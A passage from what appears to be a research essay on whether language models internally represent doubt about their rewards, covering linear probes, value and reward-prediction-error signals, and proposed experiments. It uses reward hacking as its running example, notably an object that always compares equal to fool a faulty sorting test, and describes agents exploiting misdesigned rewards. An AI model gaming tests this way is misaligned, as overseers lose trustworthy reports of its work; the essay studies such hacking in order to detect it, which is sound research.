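| Wrong | Rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The reward is misleading when exactly one of R and R* is 1. This relation is an *exclusive-or* (XOR), the standard example of a function that a weighted sum cannot compute.

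Suppose a network has one direction for correctness and another for acceptance, and nothing that combines them. A linear probe can then only compute

score = u × correctness + v × acceptance + constant

where correctness and acceptance are each 0 or 1. If the four cells are equally common, the AUROC depends on four comparisons, each between a misleading case and an accurate one:

- "Wrong, accepted" scores above "correct, accepted" only if u is negative.
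- "Correct, rejected" scores above "wrong, rejected" only if u is positive.
- "Wrong, accepted" scores above "wrong, rejected" only if v is positive.
- "Correct, rejected" scores above "correct, accepted" only if v is negative.

Whatever the weights, the probe gets one of the first two comparisons right and the other wrong, and the same is true of the last two. If a weight is zero, both comparisons in that pair are ties, and each counts as half right. The AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5. Adding noise doesn't change this as long as the noise has the same distribution in every cell.

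The same probe can look better when judged by accuracy. With u = −1 and v = 1, the score equals R − R*. A threshold of 0.5 flags the wrong answers that were accepted but misses the correct answers that were rejected, so the probe classifies 75% of cases correctly while detecting only one of the two kinds of grader error. No linear probe can do better here, because the two misleading cells always have the same average score as the two accurate ones.

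Datasets about reward hacking often hide the problem because they contrast hacks with honest solutions, and the grader accepts both. As the earlier worked example showed, doubt about the reward and doubt about the answer are then the same. The next table gives the AUROC of two scores as detectors of misleading rewards. The first score is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and the second is R − R*.

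| Test data | Score for "the answer is wrong" | R − R* |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rejected answers only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Four equal cells | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 900 accepted (half correct), 100 rejected (10 correct) | 0.91 | 0.98 |

In the last row, a probe that has no information about the grader still reaches 0.91. To find out whether it detects misleading rewards or wrong answers, a researcher would have to look separately at the ten correct answers that the grader rejected.

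The dataset of Beigi and colleagues has this gap. Three of its four categories contain accepted answers, and the fourth, "ordinary failure", contains everything the grader rejected, right or wrong. Their faulty grader ran only some of the tests, so it would rarely have rejected a program that passed all of them. This doesn't undermine their separate directions for correctness and predicted acceptance, but we cannot tell from the data whether the model combines the two into doubt.

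A researcher could combine the two features, for example by taking the absolute difference between two probes' outputs. That might make a good monitor, but the researcher rather than the agent would have computed the mismatch. A small neural network used as a probe has the same drawback, since it can learn the exclusive-or from the two separate features.

### An exclusive-or that nobody asked for

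Even if a linear probe succeeds on all four cells, the network may not have computed doubt for any purpose. The online essay *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read exclusive-ors of features even when combining them had no obvious use. One pair was whether a text contained "true" and whether it contained "banana".

Readers of the essay proposed that this happens by accident. If a network computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, a probe may be able to use that small difference. One reader tried a similar experiment on another model and got above 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their exclusive-or, which is no better than two separate features allow. The effect therefore seems to vary with the model and the features.

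*Compressed Computation* (2025) found a related effect in a toy network. A probe could read the exclusive-or of two inputs, but it needed weights as large as 13.3 to do so, compared with at most 4 for either input alone. Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, so when the data fit both a basic feature and an exclusive-or, the probe will tend to learn the basic feature, which would be correctness if the data included only accepted answers.

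These findings suggest another control, in which the experimenter could add an irrelevant feature to the prompts, such as whether the user is called Alice or Bob, and train a probe on the exclusive-or of correctness and the name. If this probe works as well as the one for misleading rewards, the misleading-reward probe may be detecting a by-product. The comparison is fair only if separate probes can detect the name and the verdict about equally well.

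### An experiment that could settle the question

The sorting example can fill all four cells with two answers and two tests. Test A is the original test, which doesn't check that the result is an ordinary list. Test B does, but its author mistyped the expected result as [1, 3, 2] instead of [1, 2, 3].

| | Test A: no type check | Test B: typo in the expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sort | Accepted, reward is right | Rejected, reward misleads |
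| Always-equal object | Accepted, reward misleads | Rejected, reward is right |

Each answer and each test appears once with an accurate reward and once with a misleading one, so a probe can't predict the label from the answer or the test alone. Both tests are faulty, so a probe that detects only whether the grader has a fault would also perform at chance. Adding a test with no faults would let a researcher study suspicion of the grader separately from doubt about the score.

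One pair of tests is not enough, because acceptance always coincides with test A. The full experiment would need many tasks and several kinds of fault, including answer keys with errors, string checkers that reject "0.5" for "1/2", and human graders who overlook mistakes. The researcher would fit the probe on some kinds of fault and test it on others, then report results for each cell as well as the overall AUROC.

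Before looking for doubt, the researcher should confirm that probes can read both correctness and predicted acceptance. If the model doesn't represent the always-equal object as wrong, or doesn't represent the typo, it has no basis for doubting the score, and a failed probe would reveal little about whether it can represent doubt. If both are readable and a linear probe for a mismatch between them stays at 0.5, the model has not combined them in a linearly readable form at that layer and token. It might still do so at a later one.

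If the probe succeeds, the next step is to steer along the probe's direction and measure how much weight the agent gives its reward. Suppose an agent submits an answer, reads its score and decides whether to keep the answer. The invented figures below show what different interventions should do.

| Intervention | Keeps answer after a score of 1 | Keeps answer after a score of 0 | Keeps answer after a trusted reviewer finds an error |
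|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| More doubt about the reward | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| More confidence in the answer | 97% | 50% | 25% |
| General damage | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Without steering, the score changes how often the agent keeps its answer by 70 percentage points. More doubt about the score should shrink that gap by making the agent keep its answer less often after a 1 and more often after a 0. A smaller gap alone isn't enough evidence of doubt, because more confidence in the answer also shrinks it. But confidence makes the agent keep its answer more often after either score. The reviewer's column is used to rule out a direction that just makes the agent ignore evidence or respond at random. Very strong doubt should reverse the gap, since an agent that is certain a pass-or-fail score is wrong should do the opposite of what the score suggests.

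This test works only if the agent has a reason to act on doubts about the score's accuracy. An agent that seeks a high observed reward would keep an accepted answer even if it were sure the grader was wrong. The experimenter should therefore tell the agent that a separate, reliable check will decide the final result.

Researchers need a different measure of doubt for an agent that never reads its score. Zhong and colleagues instructed their agents to stop and report flawed tests, and a researcher could count these reports while steering the agent's activations. More doubt should produce more reports of both tests that accept bad work and tests that reject good work. Steering along a direction that only lowers the agent's confidence in its answer should instead lead it to rewrite the code.

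## Value: how well the agent expects to do

An agent's *value* estimate is its prediction of how much reward is still to come. Researchers have read value out of neural networks for years, and some of the signals they found could easily be mistaken for confidence in the reward. But an agent can predict its reward accurately without representing whether that reward will be correct.

The value of a state s is the average total reward that the agent will collect from s onward if it keeps following its policy:

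V(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and E is an average over everything that could happen. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A language model usually receives a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of its attempt, so if γ is 1, the value is the probability that the grader will accept the finished answer. Three of the five attempts at the sorting task passed, so the value before the model writes anything is about 0.6. Once the model has defined an object that equals anything, the value rises to nearly 1. If the formula used R* instead of R, the value would start at 0.4 and fall to nearly 0 when the model defined that object.

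### Where to find the estimate

Some agents have a separate component for estimating value. Actor-critic methods, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), train an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which outputs V(s). The training program reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. Reading the critic's output requires no probe. GRPO has no critic, so if a model trained with it estimates value at all, the estimate must be in the policy's own activations.

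There is a theoretical reason to expect one there. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for varied choices as well as for high scores. The best policy in that setting satisfies

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

where π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a, Q(s, a) is the expected reward after taking it, and τ sets how random the choices are. A very good policy therefore has a close mathematical relationship to value. Xu and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as proof that a language model contains a value estimate.

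The formula also shows why a policy might not need a value estimate, since the formula depends only on the difference between Q and V. Suppose one model is choosing between two tokens that lead to success 90% and 80% of the time, and another between two that lead to success 20% and 10% of the time. The formula gives both models the same probabilities, although the first model is much more likely to succeed.

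*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, the actor only has to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. It can ignore how many parts are left, although the expected reward also depends on that number. Actors seem to carry information about value anyway. When Garcin and colleagues gave a PPO agent separate networks for acting and for estimating value, the actor's representation contained 37% more information about value than a shared network's, and the critic's contained 41% more. It is therefore reasonable to look for value in a model without a critic, even though the model could choose its actions without representing value.

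### Value in game-playing agents

Researchers first examined value estimates closely in games. OpenAI's *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for collecting a coin at the end of the level. The critic's value estimate is therefore roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level. The researchers traced this estimate to objects on the screen, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. At one point it rose from 95% to 98% for one frame because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

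They also edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while its other failures hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent used the feature they had found. The imaginary coin is an example of the misrepresentation Harding requires, because the critic's estimate followed what the network had detected and not what was on the screen.

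In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) moved the coin elsewhere and found that the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The critic also gave high value to the end of the level instead of the coin. But its estimate was highest when the agent was touching a wall, while the actor continued past the wall. A critic's estimates are therefore an imperfect guide even to what its own actor will pursue.

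*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with more varied training levels. Placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough to produce an agent that could find coins throughout the level. In the original training, reaching the coin and reaching the end always earned the same reward, so the agent was never rewarded for telling them apart.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studied a network that had learned chess by playing against itself. Linear probes could read many human chess concepts from its activations. The researchers also tried to predict the network's value output from those concepts. Early in training, the best predictor was material (which pieces each side still has). King safety and mobility became important only later.

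McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes show correlation, not causation. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that probes could read the opponent's future moves from a chess network, but swapping activations between positions did not conclusively show that the network used this information to choose its own move.

Changing the game is a more direct way to find out what a critic has learned. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a tool or mining a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers took 3,483 situations in which the agent was about to mine its first diamond and removed the diamond, the pickaxe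 or both. In 95.6% of cases, the critic gave the highest value to the version with both. It had learned that the two are worth more together, and not just that diamonds tend to precede a reward.

The same agent shows what a critic estimates when the reward is badly designed. It ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava. In Crafter, the agent gets a reward of −0.1 for losing a unit of health and +0.1 for regaining it, but the gain comes later and is therefore discounted more. With γ = 0.99, losing a unit and regaining it 20 steps later gives a total of −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ = −0.018. When few achievements remain, staying alive can have a negative expected reward, while dying in lava carries no penalty. The critic's estimate was negative in 72% of the situations just before the agent entered the lava.

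Adding a 2-point penalty for dying stopped this behaviour and led the agent to mine diamonds more often. Presumably nobody wanted the agent to jump into lava, so the original reward was at fault. The critic had learned the consequences of this fault, but it output only a low number, and it could output an equally low number for an agent about to starve.

### Value neurons in language models

Xu and colleagues looked for value inside language models. They use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the activation vector, and they call the coordinates that best predict success *value neurons*. (The same paper reports "dopamine neurons", which track changes in expected success.)

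They began by training a probe, a small two-layer network that takes the activations at one layer and outputs an estimate of V. They trained it by *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, which compares each estimate with the next one and only the last estimate with the actual reward:

- During the answer, the error is γV(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}).
- At the end, the error is R − V(s_T).

Training minimizes the sum of the squared errors. A probe could instead predict the final reward directly at every token, but Xu and colleagues worried that it would then rely on fixed features of the question and ignore how the answer was going.

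To find out how many coordinates the probe needed, they summed the sizes of the weights leading from each coordinate into the probe and removed the coordinates with the smallest sums. The probe's AUROC hardly fell even when they removed 99% of them, which in Qwen-2.5-7B leaves about 36 of the activation vector's 3,584 coordinates.

The signal is modest. Xu and colleagues tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model began its answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, using the best-performing level of pruning in each case. The models' ratings of their own confidence scored 0.52, and question length scored 0.62. For the smallest model, question length scored higher than the value neurons on both benchmarks. The probe may therefore be partly detecting how difficult a question looks. At the end of a completed answer, its AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

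Probes trained on different datasets tended to select the same coordinates, and so did probes trained on related models. Xu and colleagues compared the original Qwen-2.5-7B with a version trained with reinforcement learning, keeping the top 1% of coordinates in each. The two selections shared about 44% of their coordinates, compared with 1% expected by chance. Whatever these coordinates represent, much of it was present before the reinforcement learning.

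Xu and colleagues tested whether the model uses these coordinates by setting the top 1% to zero in layer 2 of the version trained by reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, value neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science questions | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
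| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates left MATH500 accuracy at 77.0%. A probe for predicting the next token selected an almost entirely different set, and zeroing that set didn't reduce accuracy either. The original coordinates clearly matter for reasoning, but it is much less certain that they matter because they represent value.

One reason for caution is that a few coordinates in language models take unusually large values, and removing them can damage a model whatever they represent. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their value neurons overlap with these outliers. Removing the outliers found by four existing methods lowered MATH500 accuracy by at most 9.4 percentage points, while removing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2. Large activations therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole effect, but Xu and colleagues still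 list them as an unresolved confound. The overlap in value neurons between models does not resolve it, because two models descended from the same original could also share their outliers.

Xu and colleagues also concede that a probe trained on a different sample of answers might select different neurons. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) explains that when many activations are correlated, a probe can select a small set that predicts well, even though other activations also carry the information.

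Answer length might also explain the contrast with factual recall. A mathematical solution is much longer than the name of a city, so small amounts of damage have more chances to ruin it. If each token had a 0.3% chance of ruining the answer, 59% of 300-token solutions would fail, but only 1.5% of five-token answers would. A fairer comparison would use tasks that need equally long answers.

It is also unclear why removing a value estimate should make a model worse at mathematics. Zeroing the value neurons in layer 5 reduced MATH500 accuracy to 1.2%, which looks more like a general loss of problem-solving ability than the loss of a value estimate. We might expect a model without a value estimate to give up at the wrong time or stop checking doubtful steps. A more specific test would change the estimate without erasing it, then count how often the model abandons an approach or rechecks its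 work.

### Probes for confidence in the answer

Xu and colleagues set the reward to 1 when the answer was correct and 0 otherwise, so the value they measured is the probability that the model will answer correctly. Their probe is therefore as much a probe for confidence in the answer as for expected reward.

In 2022, Kadavath and co-authors at Anthropic trained an extra output, called a value head, to predict whether a language model could answer a question. They also measured *P(True)*, the probability that the model assigns to its own proposed answer being correct.

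More recent work measures confidence during long chains of reasoning, in which a model often reaches an answer, writes something like "wait", and tries again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split such chains into segments that each contained one intermediate answer. They used another model to label each answer right or wrong, then trained a probe to predict the label from the activations at the end of the segment. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on a mathematics dataset and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The equivalent probe did much worse on a similar model that had not been trained in long reasoning.

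The probe's probabilities were also close to the true rates, off by an average of only 3 percentage points on the mathematics dataset. Doubt is a probability too, so trainers would need more than a ranking of cases to know how likely a particular reward was to be wrong. But the probabilities were less accurate on new subjects. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers to competition mathematics problems as well as one trained on those problems, with an AUROC of about 0.8 in both cases, but its probabilities were off by 31 points instead of 10.

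Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the model once an intermediate answer looked reliable, which cut token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. The model's activations evidently contained useful information about its answers that it was not using to decide when to stop.

Some of this information is available very early. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied a model that passes its activations through the same layers several times. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model stated an answer, a probe on its activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. A simple classifier given the text of the question and the same 48 tokens reached 0.641. The activations therefore improved on a basic analysis of the text, but the test included only 45 wrong answers, and a stronger text classifier could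 match the probe.

Reinforcement learning can make it easier to read from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. In their Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The AUROC of a linear probe for correctness rose from 0.912 before training to 0.982 after it. In 490 attempts where the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the probe's average estimate fell from 0.86 to 0.15.

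Yeung and Ramaswamy also steered the model along the probe's direction just before it wrote its answer. At a moderate strength, it answered 59.8% of problems correctly, compared with 57.7% for a random direction, but at two other strengths the random direction did better. They concluded that the probe can detect correctness but cannot control it. Making a model more confident should not improve its arithmetic, so this is weaker evidence against a representation of confidence than it may seem. It would be more informative to measure whether steering changes how often the model checks its work.

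### Why value is not doubt

People might use "an agent's confidence in its reward" to mean either value or confidence in the answer. Both differ from doubt about the reward, and an observer who knew both still couldn't work out that doubt. The table shows what an agent should estimate in five situations, before it receives a score.

| Situation | Value | Confidence in the answer | Doubt about the reward |
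|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sorting function, original test | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Always-equal object, original test | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Right answer, grader that tosses a coin | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Even chance of a right answer, perfect grader | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Even chance of a right answer, grader that reverses every verdict | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The honest function and the always-equal object have the same value because the test will accept both. A perfect value probe would give them the same score, although the reward is right only for the honest function. Confidence in the answer separates these two cases, but it doesn't separate the last two rows, where value and confidence are both 50% even though one grader is always right and the other is always wrong. A grader could always be wrong if, for example, its answer key for true-or-false questions had the two labels swapped.

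Value minus confidence gives the expected error in the reward, but wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers can cancel out, as in the last row. To estimate doubt, the agent must represent how the verdict depends on whether the answer is right.

A more basic problem with existing language-model probes is that their training data doesn't separate correctness from reward. Xu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Yeung and Ramaswamy all labelled answers by whether they were correct, on tasks meant to reward correct answers. A probe trained on such data could be detecting whether the answer is right or whether a grader will accept it. At the start of an answer, it could also be detecting how easy the question looks. Training the probe by TD learning does not help, because the final reward is still the correctness label. Similarly, only levels that separated the coin from the end of the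 level could show which one the CoinRun agent had learned to seek.

An explicit critic is less ambiguous, because its training target is the observed reward. With enough training on the faulty sorting test, a critic should give the always-equal object a value close to 1. If the test's expected result contained a typo, the critic should give a correct sorting function a value close to 0. A researcher who knew the function was correct could take that low value as a sign of a broken test, but the critic would give the same value to a function that crashes.

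## Reward prediction error: how the agent registers a surprising reward

A value estimate is a forecast, and each new reward shows how good the forecast was. The *reward prediction error* is the difference between what arrives and what the agent expected. In its step-by-step form it is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the value of the situation the agent was in, and V(s′) is the value of the situation it has reached. A positive error means that things are going better than expected. The agent then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new information:

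V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step.

A prediction error can occur before any reward arrives. In the sorting example, the value is 0.6 before the model writes anything and nearly 1 once it has defined the always-equal object, so writing that object produces an error of about +0.4. When the false reward of 1 arrives, the error is close to 0 because the value is already nearly 1.

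Brains show the same pattern. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a classic experiment in which a light came on before a monkey received juice. At first, the monkey's dopamine cells fired more when the juice arrived. After training, they fired more when the light came on instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed.

GRPO's advantage is also a reward minus an expected reward, but the training program computes it outside the model. Several studies have looked for an error signal inside models.

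### Learning from rewards in a prompt

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first study of this kind in a language model. Llama 3 70B played a small game described in its prompt. In each episode, it chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again to earn points. The first choice never earned points, so playing well required crediting it with points that came later. The prompt recorded all earlier episodes, and the model's weights never changed. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each, with random moves in the first seven, and often found the best sequence. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

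Llama's choices resembled those of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a value for each action in each situation and updates that value using the temporal-difference (TD) error. Q-learning predicted the choices better than a version that used only immediate points, and much better than a model that repeated earlier moves.

The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each of Llama's 80 layers. One feature in layer 34 correlated with the Q-learning model's TD error at r = 0.58, which means the two share about a third of their variation. The feature's activation also jumped when the rules of the game changed midway. The correlation would be modest evidence by itself, because the researchers picked the best match from many features.

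Switching off the TD feature gave stronger evidence, because Llama then earned fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Switching off the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When the researchers instead forced the TD feature to a strongly negative value, the value and error signals in later blocks weakened.

In a second task, Llama had to predict the next move of a Q-learning agent crossing a 5 × 5 grid. The prompt listed the agent's previous moves, with −1 point for each step and +1 for reaching the goal. Llama predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was not just copying patterns in the moves. Features in the later blocks reached correlations of at least 0.75 with the TD error. Switching off four of them made the predictions clearly worse, while switching off four poorly correlated features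 made little difference.

The random rewards could also have been used to test whether Llama can detect an unreliable reward signal. If it had detected that the rewards were meaningless, it should have ignored them and predicted the moves as well as it did from a prompt without rewards. Demircan and colleagues tested a prompt without rewards, but they compared it and the random-reward prompt only with the original prompt, not with each other.

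A third task had no rewards. Llama read a long sequence of words produced by a random walk through a hidden network and predicted the next word. An agent can use TD errors here to learn which words tend to appear soon after which others. Features in Llama again correlated with those errors, at up to r = 0.60. Switching one of them off reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the best possible was 25%. An error signal in a language model therefore doesn't have to concern reward. Because the researchers trained separate autoencoders for each task, we can't tell whether Llama uses one general signal or several.

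The timing of the measurements also matters when looking for doubt. In the first game, Demircan and colleagues recorded the activations just before each choice and compared them with an average of the TD errors from the last four steps. Their feature is therefore closer to a running record of recent surprises than to a reaction to one score. A judgment about a particular score could appear at that score and be gone by the next choice.

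### How a network could compute the error

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle run TD learning on its own input. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a result by Jiuqi Wang and co-authors, in which each layer of a simplified transformer performs one round of updates if its weights have the right values:

w_(l+1) = w_l + Σ (R_(i+1) + γ w_l·φ_(i+1) − w_l·φ_i) φ_i

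φ_i is a list of numbers describing the i-th situation in the prompt, and w_l·φ_i is the value that layer l gives it. The part in brackets is the TD error. The sum runs over all the rewards in the prompt, and each counts equally. A network that discounted doubtful rewards would have to multiply each term by a further number for how credible that reward is.

Attention could supply such a number. It determines how much each earlier token in a transformer contributes to a later one, and each layer has many *attention heads* that do this separately. Song and colleagues examined the heads of Qwen3-32B on a creative writing task in which each earlier answer had a score of 1 or 10. In 597 of 2,048 heads (29%), attention to an answer correlated with its score, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some heads attended more to high-scoring answers and others to low-scoring ones. But a head that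 tracks the quality of the writing would show the same pattern as one that tracks the score, unless some of the scores were wrong.

Researchers proposed this kind of learning for recurrent networks before large language models existed. In 2018, Jane Wang and co-authors suggested that the brain's prefrontal cortex works like Duan and colleagues' slot-machine network. They proposed that dopamine slowly sets the connections in the cortex, as training does in the network. Such a network doesn't have to contain a TD error, because training rewards good choices, however the network makes them.

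### Surprise while writing an answer

A model can register that its answer has started to go better or worse even if it never reads its score and so cannot be surprised by it. Xu and colleagues, who also found the value neurons, looked for such changes and called the coordinates that track them *dopamine neurons*.

To label the data, they divided each math solution into paragraphs. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the solution several times and used the share of correct answers as the value at that point. If 3 of 10 completions started just before a paragraph are correct, and 8 of 10 started just after it are, the paragraph has a TD error of about +0.5. They then trained a probe to predict this error from the model's activations.

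These estimates are noisy. With ten completions per paragraph and a true success rate of 50% throughout, two neighbouring estimates would typically differ by about 0.2 from luck alone. Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs with an error larger than 0.3 in either direction. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 over all layers, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. With a threshold of 0.1, the correlation was 0.15. The probe therefore partly distinguishes large gains from large losses, but is less informative about ordinary steps. As with the value neurons, removing most of the coordinates from the probe hardly changed the correlation.

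One coordinate in layer 5 shows this pattern. Its activity peaked when the model found the key step in a problem that the model at first seemed likely to fail. In another problem, it fell sharply when the model made a mistake after a promising start. In a third, it spiked at an important conclusion and then returned to a low level while the model finished the solution, whereas a value signal should have stayed high. These are a few chosen cases, and Xu and colleagues did not switch off the dopamine neurons to test whether the model uses them.

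The return to baseline also distinguishes this coordinate from a related axis. *How's it going*, an online summary of work at New York University with David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov, describes models trained in a maze where some emoji earned reward and others punishment. The researchers extracted one direction for moves towards rewarded emoji and another for moves towards punished emoji. The two directions were roughly opposite, and the axis they formed also separated correct from incorrect answers to mathematics and general knowledge questions, even among answers of similar confidence. Steering along the axis changed how positive the model sounded and how often it backtracked, including in a copy that had not been trained in the maze. The axis seems to track how well things are going, which is closer to value than to surprise.

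Xu and colleagues also used the dopamine probe to guide a model's reasoning. After each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, and the search kept the one with the highest reward prediction error, as estimated by the probe. Across three models, this method solved 72.3% of problems, compared with 66.1% for choosing a continuation at random and 67.3% for choosing by the model's own estimate of whether each was correct. A probe trained on one mathematics benchmark also helped on another.

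These labels, like those for the value neurons, do not separate correctness from acceptance, but the sorting test would. When the model writes the always-equal object, the probability of passing rises by about 0.4 and the probability of a correct answer falls by about the same amount. If the dopamine neurons peak at that point, they follow acceptance; if they dip, they follow correctness. A search guided by neurons that follow acceptance would choose the hack. Neither result would show that the model had compared acceptance with correctness.

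### Why surprise is not doubt

A surprising reward has at least two explanations. The agent may have been wrong about the task, for instance because its answer was better than it thought, or the reward may be wrong. The reward prediction error is the same size in both cases.

Surprise can nevertheless look like doubt in an experiment. The agent in the earlier example gave its grader a 10% chance of accepting everything. It should therefore expect to pass 16% of the time when its answer is 5% likely to be right, and 94% of the time when its answer is 95% likely to be right. Subtracting these expectations from the verdicts gives the prediction errors.

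| Confidence in the answer | Verdict | Prediction error | Doubt about the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Accepted | +0.84 | 70% |
| 95% | Accepted | +0.06 | 0.6% |
| 5% | Rejected | −0.16 | 0.1% |
| 95% | Rejected | −0.94 | 28% |

The two scores that deserve serious doubt also cause large prediction errors, so on these data a probe for the size of the surprise could be mistaken for a probe for doubt. It would miss the doubt in a deliberate hack, where the agent knows the reward will be false and is not surprised when it comes. It would also wrongly indicate doubt when the agent solves a hard problem by luck under a grader it knows to be sound, because the surprise is large but the agent has no reason to doubt the reward.

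A good example of the first explanation comes from *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*. Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) trained mice on a task with two hidden states, one with small rewards and one with large rewards, then occasionally gave them intermediate rewards. The dopamine response did not rise steadily with reward size, as it would have if the mice's expectations had stayed fixed.

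A mouse that is unsure which state it is in can use the reward to work it out. Suppose the reward is usually 1 in the small-reward state and 10 in the large-reward state. A reward of 4 suggests the small-reward state, so the prediction error is about +3. A reward of 7 suggests the large-reward state, so the error is about −3, even though the reward is larger. The mouse can change its belief about which state it is in without questioning whether the reward was accurate.

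### Learning less from a doubted reward

Doubt should show in what the agent learns. Suppose an answer has a value of 0.2, the agent receives a final reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The error is 0.8, and the new value is

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

Now suppose the agent believes, as in the earlier example, that there is a 62% chance that its grader accepts everything. A verdict from such a grader carries no information about the answer, so the agent should take only the remaining 38% of the step:

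0.2 + 0.5 × 0.38 × 0.8 = 0.35

The error is the same as before, but the agent learns less from it.

Scaling the step works here because a grader that accepts everything is uninformative. A more general rule replaces the observed reward with the agent's best estimate of the intended reward after seeing it. If there is a 62% chance that the grader accepts everything, that estimate is 0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.504, which gives the same new value as scaling the step. The rule also covers graders that mislead systematically.

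| What the agent believes about the grader | Estimated intended reward | Corrected error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is sound | 1 | +0.8 | 0.6 |
| 62% chance that it accepts everything | 0.504 | +0.304 | 0.35 |
| It certainly accepts everything | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| It certainly reverses every verdict | 0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

This assumes the agent is estimating the intended reward. If it is only predicting its score, it has no reason to give any reward less weight, so an agent that learns fully from a reward does not necessarily trust it.

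People discount doubtful rewards, though imperfectly. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) had 204 people choose between pairs of slot machines. Participants never saw their true winnings, only reports from three computer characters. They knew that one character always told the truth, one did so 75% of the time and one 50% of the time. Their bonus depended on the true results, so they had a reason to care about accuracy.

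Favourable reports made people more likely to choose the same machine again, and the effect was larger when the reporter was more credible. In log-odds, it was 1.41 for the truthful character, 0.49 for the one that was right 75% of the time and about 0.26 for the one that was right half the time. The last figure should have been zero, because those reports were no better than coin tosses, although the instructions did not spell this out. People therefore took the source's credibility into account, but not fully. The design would also suit a language model, because the experimenter can keep the reported reward the same and vary only the credibility of whoever reports it.

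An agent can also take a smaller step because it was confident in its choice. *Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions* (Liebana, Fritsche and Lak, 2024) reviews experiments in which animals judged unclear sights, sounds or smells. When the evidence was clear, dopamine activity was higher before the result and lower when the reward arrived. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (Lak, Okun and colleagues, 2020) explains this in mice by treating the predicted value of a choice as the animal's confidence in it multiplied by the value of the reward. For a reward worth 1, the prediction error after a success is 0.1 if the animal was 90% confident and 0.4 if it was 60% confident.

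The step is smaller here because the expected reward was higher; the animal trusts the reward just as much. When the choice fails, the more confident animal has the larger error, −0.9 compared with −0.6, and revises its estimate more. A learner that followed this rule under a faulty grader would learn most from a rejection when it had the strongest reason to question that rejection. Doubt about the reward, by contrast, should reduce the step after both successes and failures.

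*Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* calls even the link to confidence controversial, because simpler measures of how difficult the choice was could explain some of the same responses.

### Do networks discount false rewards?

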